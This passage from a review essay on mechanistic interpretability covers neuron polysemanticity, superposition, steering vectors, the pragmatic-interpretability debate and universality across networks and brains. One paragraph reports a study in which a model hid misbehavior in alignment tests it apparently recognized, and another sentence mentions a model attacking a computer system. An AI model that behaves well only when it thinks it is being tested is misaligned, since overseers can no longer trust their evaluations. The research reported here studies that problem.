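Surveys of what makes neurons fire and surveys of what neurons add measure different things, so these numbers do not show a rise from 0 to 90 or 99 percent. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fires when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when one concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John". It would count as clean in a survey of what neurons add, though it might well count as polysemantic in a survey of what makes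 them fire.

The studies also count different things. Cammarata counts a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative as two clean poles. The neurons in the 2023 one-layer model could not go below zero, so they had no second pole. Jermyn scored weak activations along with strong ones, whereas Tigges and colleagues' descriptions work best on strong ones. The figures of 200 neurons and 92.2 percent do not measure whether neurons are interpretable, because a small circuit could consist entirely of neurons that nobody understands. Someone would have to score an old model and a new one on the same rubric to tell whether the models are better or the measures are more lenient.

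The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, responds to the Goodfire results by recalling that the original reason for studying transformers was to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

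### More neurons in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a replication on 23 open models, complicates the finding that most activations hardly matter. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that do not use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

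Goodfire's figure is also low partly because Tigges and colleagues left out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept was about 18 percent rather than 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them.

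These results don't show that individual neurons are uninterpretable. A larger model may need more neurons because it uses more information, and each neuron could still respond to a single feature. The replication matters more for the essay's claim about circuits, because if 286,000 neurons contribute to predicting one token, no one could follow them all, even with a perfect label for each.

### Superposition outside the neurons

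Legible neurons would not rule out superposition either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions, and this could happen in the residual stream instead of the MLP. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it does, because the need for compression is greater in the stream, which all the layers share and which usually has fewer dimensions than a single layer has neurons. If features overlapped among the neurons too, she expects the interference would create too much noise, and the benefit would probably not justify correcting the errors. She also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into components found fewer active components than there are MLP neurons. On this view, the 2023 autoencoders were applied to a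 part of the model that has little superposition to undo.

Researchers at Anthropic have not adopted that view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from polysemantic neurons, but they also describe a problem that would remain even if every feature had a single meaning. Features in different layers connect through the residual stream, so one can calculate a weight between almost any two of them. Because the stream is too narrow to keep all the features apart, some of these weights serve no purpose or do harm. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Olah and colleagues could read a circuit in InceptionV1 largely from its weights, but a reader of a language model also has to know which weights to ignore.

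### A direction with four meanings

Critics have also disputed the essay's claim that features correspond to directions. In Olah's later formulation, adding two features' vectors represents both features together, and a longer vector represents a stronger feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both rules. Hewitt trained steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its activations. One vector, applied at four strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks, including negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behavior, but adding them together produced an unrelated third behavior.

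Optimization found these vectors, so one could object that the model might never produce such activations itself. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and the directions found by autoencoders are not obviously more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. That answers critics who rely on those methods, but it does not refute a weaker form of the essay's claim, which was about directions that form in training. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But the experiments show that a direction need not have the same meaning at every strength, so a label tested at one strength may be wrong at another. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread had treated features that occupy several dimensions as a manageable complication, but said that if representations were not linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board".

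### Natural science or usefulness

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading groups in the field, had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had turned to problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. The team now wanted to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to stand in for the real goal.

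The team's main evidence was its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but it could not say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, which proved largely false.

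Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used an investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model of useful work. The model's rate of misbehavior in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognized the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda concluded that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. But the 8 percent reveals hidden misbehavior only if the direction really represents awareness of a test, and not something else that makes the model behave worse when removed. Useful results like this still depend on true claims about the inside of the network, which "Zoom In" called for researchers to establish.

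Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject more of the program in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a neural network, like the weather, is a complex system whose behavior emerges from countless weak interactions, and that meteorologists do not predict the weather from individual molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain them, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. An explanation that short would also omit the rare cases where much of the danger lies. They add that a decade of methods, from feature visualization to autoencoders, produced excitement but almost no practical benefit.

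The argument about length is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but the essay did not promise one. Biologists cannot explain an organism in one paragraph either, yet they know a great deal about cells. The argument is a more serious objection to the hope that small, well-tested circuits will eventually add up to an explanation of what a model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, by finding and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. Hewitt's vectors are a problem for that approach too, because it must also assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it is applied.

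In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Leo Gao responded on behalf of those who still put understanding first. He argued that knowing a network's mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. One commenter on the DeepMind post defended curiosity by arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. DeepMind's team did not call for ambitious research to stop, so the dispute was largely about how many people should do it.

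Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used neurons to detect harmful text without further training, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately trained into a model.

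On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to fully understand a model's mechanisms, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so they are harder to monitor from their text alone. Investigators also need to know why a model took an unwanted action, such as attacking a real computer system. The team still lists the basic science of model cognition among its research directions.

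## Comparisons between networks, and between networks and brains

Most of the studies described so far looked inside one model at a time. Whether their findings hold in other models depends on universality, the claim for which Olah and colleagues had the least evidence. They began with the widely accepted finding that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images learns to respond to simple edges and stripes. They then showed two features from later layers, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ in design. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and in plain networks they trained from scratch.

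A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its field of view and only smooth, gradual changes on the other. Like curve detectors, these neurons come in families that cover different orientations. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected this feature and were confused by it at first. Finding it in different networks is therefore somewhat better evidence than finding curves, which researchers might see because they hope to.

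The essay calls its evidence, two features in four networks, "anecdotal." Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but such neurons may still detect different things, like dogs and dog fur. For stricter proof, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to first characterize several features carefully and show that those same features form in many models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them across several layers.

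Later studies have tested claims of different strengths about how networks resemble each other, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. Two networks have similar overall representations if they treat the same inputs as similar to each other, even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. They share features if particular neurons or directions respond to the same things, and they share circuits if similar weights also connect those features. They may also share only an abstract algorithm, carrying out the same steps with different parts.

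### Matching neurons and features

To look for shared features, researchers usually run two models on the same inputs and correlate the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other:

ρ = average of (u − ū)(v − v̄) / (σᵤσᵥ)

Here u and v are the activations of the two neurons, ū and v̄ are their averages, and σᵤ and σᵥ are their standard deviations. If one neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 6, and another's are 0, 0, 1 and 3, their correlation is 1, although the second neuron fires half as strongly. Each neuron's best match is the neuron whose activations correlate most highly with its own.

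Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that matched across them. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will match well by luck, so they also matched each neuron against random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with the other models exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed, compared with 4.16 percent in the small version.

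These figures are low for models with the same design and training data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it were unusual in other ways. They fired rarely and strongly, and most had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a medical context or to a comma just before the current token. One made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, the range of most years in text. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all of them.

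Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 percent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 percent after 300,000, and more than 80 percent of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off non-universal ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes the control as removing *all* non-universal neurons, about 94 percent of the total, and it would be very surprising if that barely changed a model's predictions.

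Two models can have the same features even if few of their neurons match, since a feature could be one neuron in one model and a combination of neurons in the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, avoided this problem by matching the features found by sparse autoencoders. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model that has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token.

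On average, a Pythia feature's best match in Mamba had a correlation of 0.681, much higher than the baseline of below 0.2 for random autoencoders. Matching Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different seed gave 0.725, and matching two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave only 0.806. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore came from the method, and changing the architecture lowered the correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons matched much less well between Pythia and Mamba, with a correlation of 0.291.

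The best-matching features tended to be the simplest, such as those that fire on a single token. That weakens the result, because both models learned from the same text and split it into the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder had found single-token features even in a model with shuffled weights. A random autoencoder does not control for such features, so a better baseline would be autoencoders trained on two models with random weights.

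Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit in transformers and Mamba. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, a language model tends to predict "Lovelace". In a transformer, one attention head marks "Lovelace" as the token that came after "Ada", and a second head, called an induction head, uses the mark to find it again. Mamba has no attention heads, but it also combines each token with the one before and looks up the result later. It stores the pair one position late, on the token after "Lovelace", and the researchers could not explain why. The two models use the same algorithm here, but they don't share the weights or components that the essay's stricter proof would require.

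### A survey of 162 vision models

The broadest comparison covers vision models, the kind of network the essay studied. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each model, they calculated how similarly its second-to-last layer represented every pair of photographs, then broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might group animals, and another might group red things. The researchers matched dimensions between every pair of models and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every other model.

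The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even the highest was well below the practical maximum of about 0.84, which came from repeating the analysis on a single model. The more universal dimensions were much easier for people to understand. Raters found no common theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 percent of the most universal ones. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were.

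This supports the idea of a catalog of common visual features, but the catalog would be incomplete. Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. The dimensions describe how a model groups images, but the study did not trace the weights that produce the grouping.

### Adding on a clock

Small arithmetic tasks allow stricter tests because researchers can work out a network's whole method and check it against known mathematics. The most popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 6, for example, 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps around to 2.

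Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer trained on this kind of task places the numbers on circles and scores each possible answer c using waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where a and b are the numbers to add, n is the number of hours, and k is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. For 5 + 4 with n = 7, the scores at two frequencies are:

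| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at the correct answer, 2. With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the runners-up. With two, the margin is 1.60, because the waves don't line up at the other answers. This is why a network benefits from learning several frequencies.

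Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this method to other groups. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where doing one shuffle and then a second gives the same result as a single shuffle from the set. One can represent each element by a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. It then adds up the diagonal of the product, and this sum is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is twice the cosine above.

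Chughtai and colleagues tested this in one network by removing parts of its computation. When they removed the main matrix product from the neurons' activity, the network's loss rose from nearly zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from random guessing. They then trained networks of two designs on seven groups and concluded that all used the algorithm.

But most groups have several suitable sets of matrices. In 50 runs that differed only in their random seed, networks trained on the shuffles of five objects varied in which sets they learned and how many, and they did not consistently learn the simplest. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak" universality, meaning a shared family of solutions, and against the "strong" form, in which every network learns the same features and circuits. A periodic table might still be possible, but it would list the features and circuits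 a network could learn, and researchers would have to examine each network to find out which ones it had.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon cast doubt on even the shared algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two methods. The networks Nanda had studied appeared to add the angles of the two numbers, as on a clock. This requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it treated all inputs alike, the network seemed to average the two points on the circle instead. The network can then find the sum from the direction of the midpoint, by determining which slice of the circle, like a slice of pizza, the midpoint falls in.

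In the Pizza method, the score for each answer has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

On the seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. At k = 1, the Clock method gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza method gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the center, where the slices meet. The network uses several circles, which makes up for such low scores. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and was 91.4 percent when they kept three.

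The researchers used the formulas to tell the methods apart. For single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. As the researchers gradually increased attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither method, and by a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task arranged the numbers in circles at all.

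McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both methods are versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves 4 when divided by 5, it must be 4, 9 or 14, so it is 14. The theorem does not apply directly to a prime such as 59, which cannot be split into smaller factors, but the networks do something similar with approximate groups. In the table above, the first wave is positive for the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the second for 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

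This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this over a wide range of n. They could also replace neurons in networks of up to four layers with simple fitted waves without reducing accuracy. They argue that the account also covers shuffles, because Dashiell Stander and colleagues had reexamined networks trained on shuffles and found circuits that use exact groups of this kind, not the matrix products Chughtai had proposed. One worry is that almost any two methods look alike when described abstractly enough. The prediction about frequencies makes this description testable to some extent, but networks that fit it can still differ in their detailed weights.

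In December 2025, the same team studied all the neurons with the same frequency together, rather than one by one, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). Across hundreds of trained networks, the inputs to these neurons formed nearly the same flat disc whether or not attention was free to vary. The team found the same disc in the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. A third design, which received the two numbers side by side, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead. The disc is a flattened version of that surface.

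This greatly weakens the best-known counterexample to universality. But two networks that begin with the same shape can still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between a and b, which is one of the things Zhong and colleagues measured. The result also covers only modular addition, a task with very few good solutions.

Larger language models have shown less agreement. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop paper, examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters identify the larger of two numbers. Qwen models had a consistent circuit at every size, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Models in one family usually share much of their training data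 and procedure, so agreement among the Qwen models is weak evidence for universality. The differences between families are more informative, but a more abstract description might unite these circuits as well.

### Looking for the same feature in a brain

Olah and colleagues suggested a bolder test: find a feature in a network first, then look for it in an animal. Discovering it there would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Neuroscientists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding them in networks was encouraging but gave no new prediction about brains. Some neuroscientists had told the group that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for the new test.

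Ding, Tran and colleagues found something similar in *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2023). They fitted a network to recordings from mouse neurons, used it to generate varied images that should excite a particular neuron, and confirmed the effect in live mice. Some neurons had a field of view with two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the texture in the other could shift position. In natural images that excited these neurons, the boundary between the parts tended to follow the edges of objects, with finer detail on one side than the other.

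Like high-low frequency detectors, these neurons compare two neighboring regions and could help find boundaries that a simple edge detector would miss. The match is not exact, because the network's neurons respond to a difference in the fineness of detail, while the two regions compared by a mouse neuron differ in how much variation it tolerates in each. The study partly supports the prediction, but it does not examine whether similar connections produce the two kinds of neuron.

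Mahner and colleagues offer broader but less specific evidence. They used the dimensions from their 162 vision models to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. Models with more universal dimensions made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74. Universal dimensions were also modestly better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. They were correct 42 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for model-specific dimensions and 33 percent for guessing. This is evidence that networks and primates group objects in similar ways, not that they use the same features or circuits.

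### Why the likeness arises

One explanation for the resemblance between networks and brains is that they model the same reality. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a single best representation of the world as they become more capable. If so, the differences between models would mostly be errors that disappear with more data and capacity.

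Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, disagree. *Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but it does not see red. A larger brain and more experience would not give the bee human representations, because it would still have different senses and needs. Bosch and colleagues argue that networks, similarly, resemble each other to the extent that they share constraints, including training data, architecture and objectives. They accept that some features may be common to all animals, such as a signal for solid obstacles, but attribute these to overlapping constraints rather than a single ideal representation.

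The two views conflict most clearly over differences between representations. If there is one best representation, whatever a network does not share with others should be mostly noise. Bosch and colleagues expect the differences to be systematic and useful, citing the sixteen types of light receptor in mantis shrimp and the preference of many vision networks for texture over shape.

Mahner and colleagues' survey gives each side some support. Raters could make little sense of most model-specific dimensions, as one would expect if those dimensions were noise, although a network could also use a feature that means nothing to people. But the training task also mattered: among networks with the same design and images, those trained to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on simpler visual tasks, such as removing noise from an image. In a separate set of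 four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of those trained on varied objects. Many of the 162 models learned from similar photographs for similar purposes, so their agreement alone cannot show that they have converged on reality.

High-low frequency detectors would make a good test case. If they form because photographs often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, they should be rarer in a network trained only on images that are in focus throughout.
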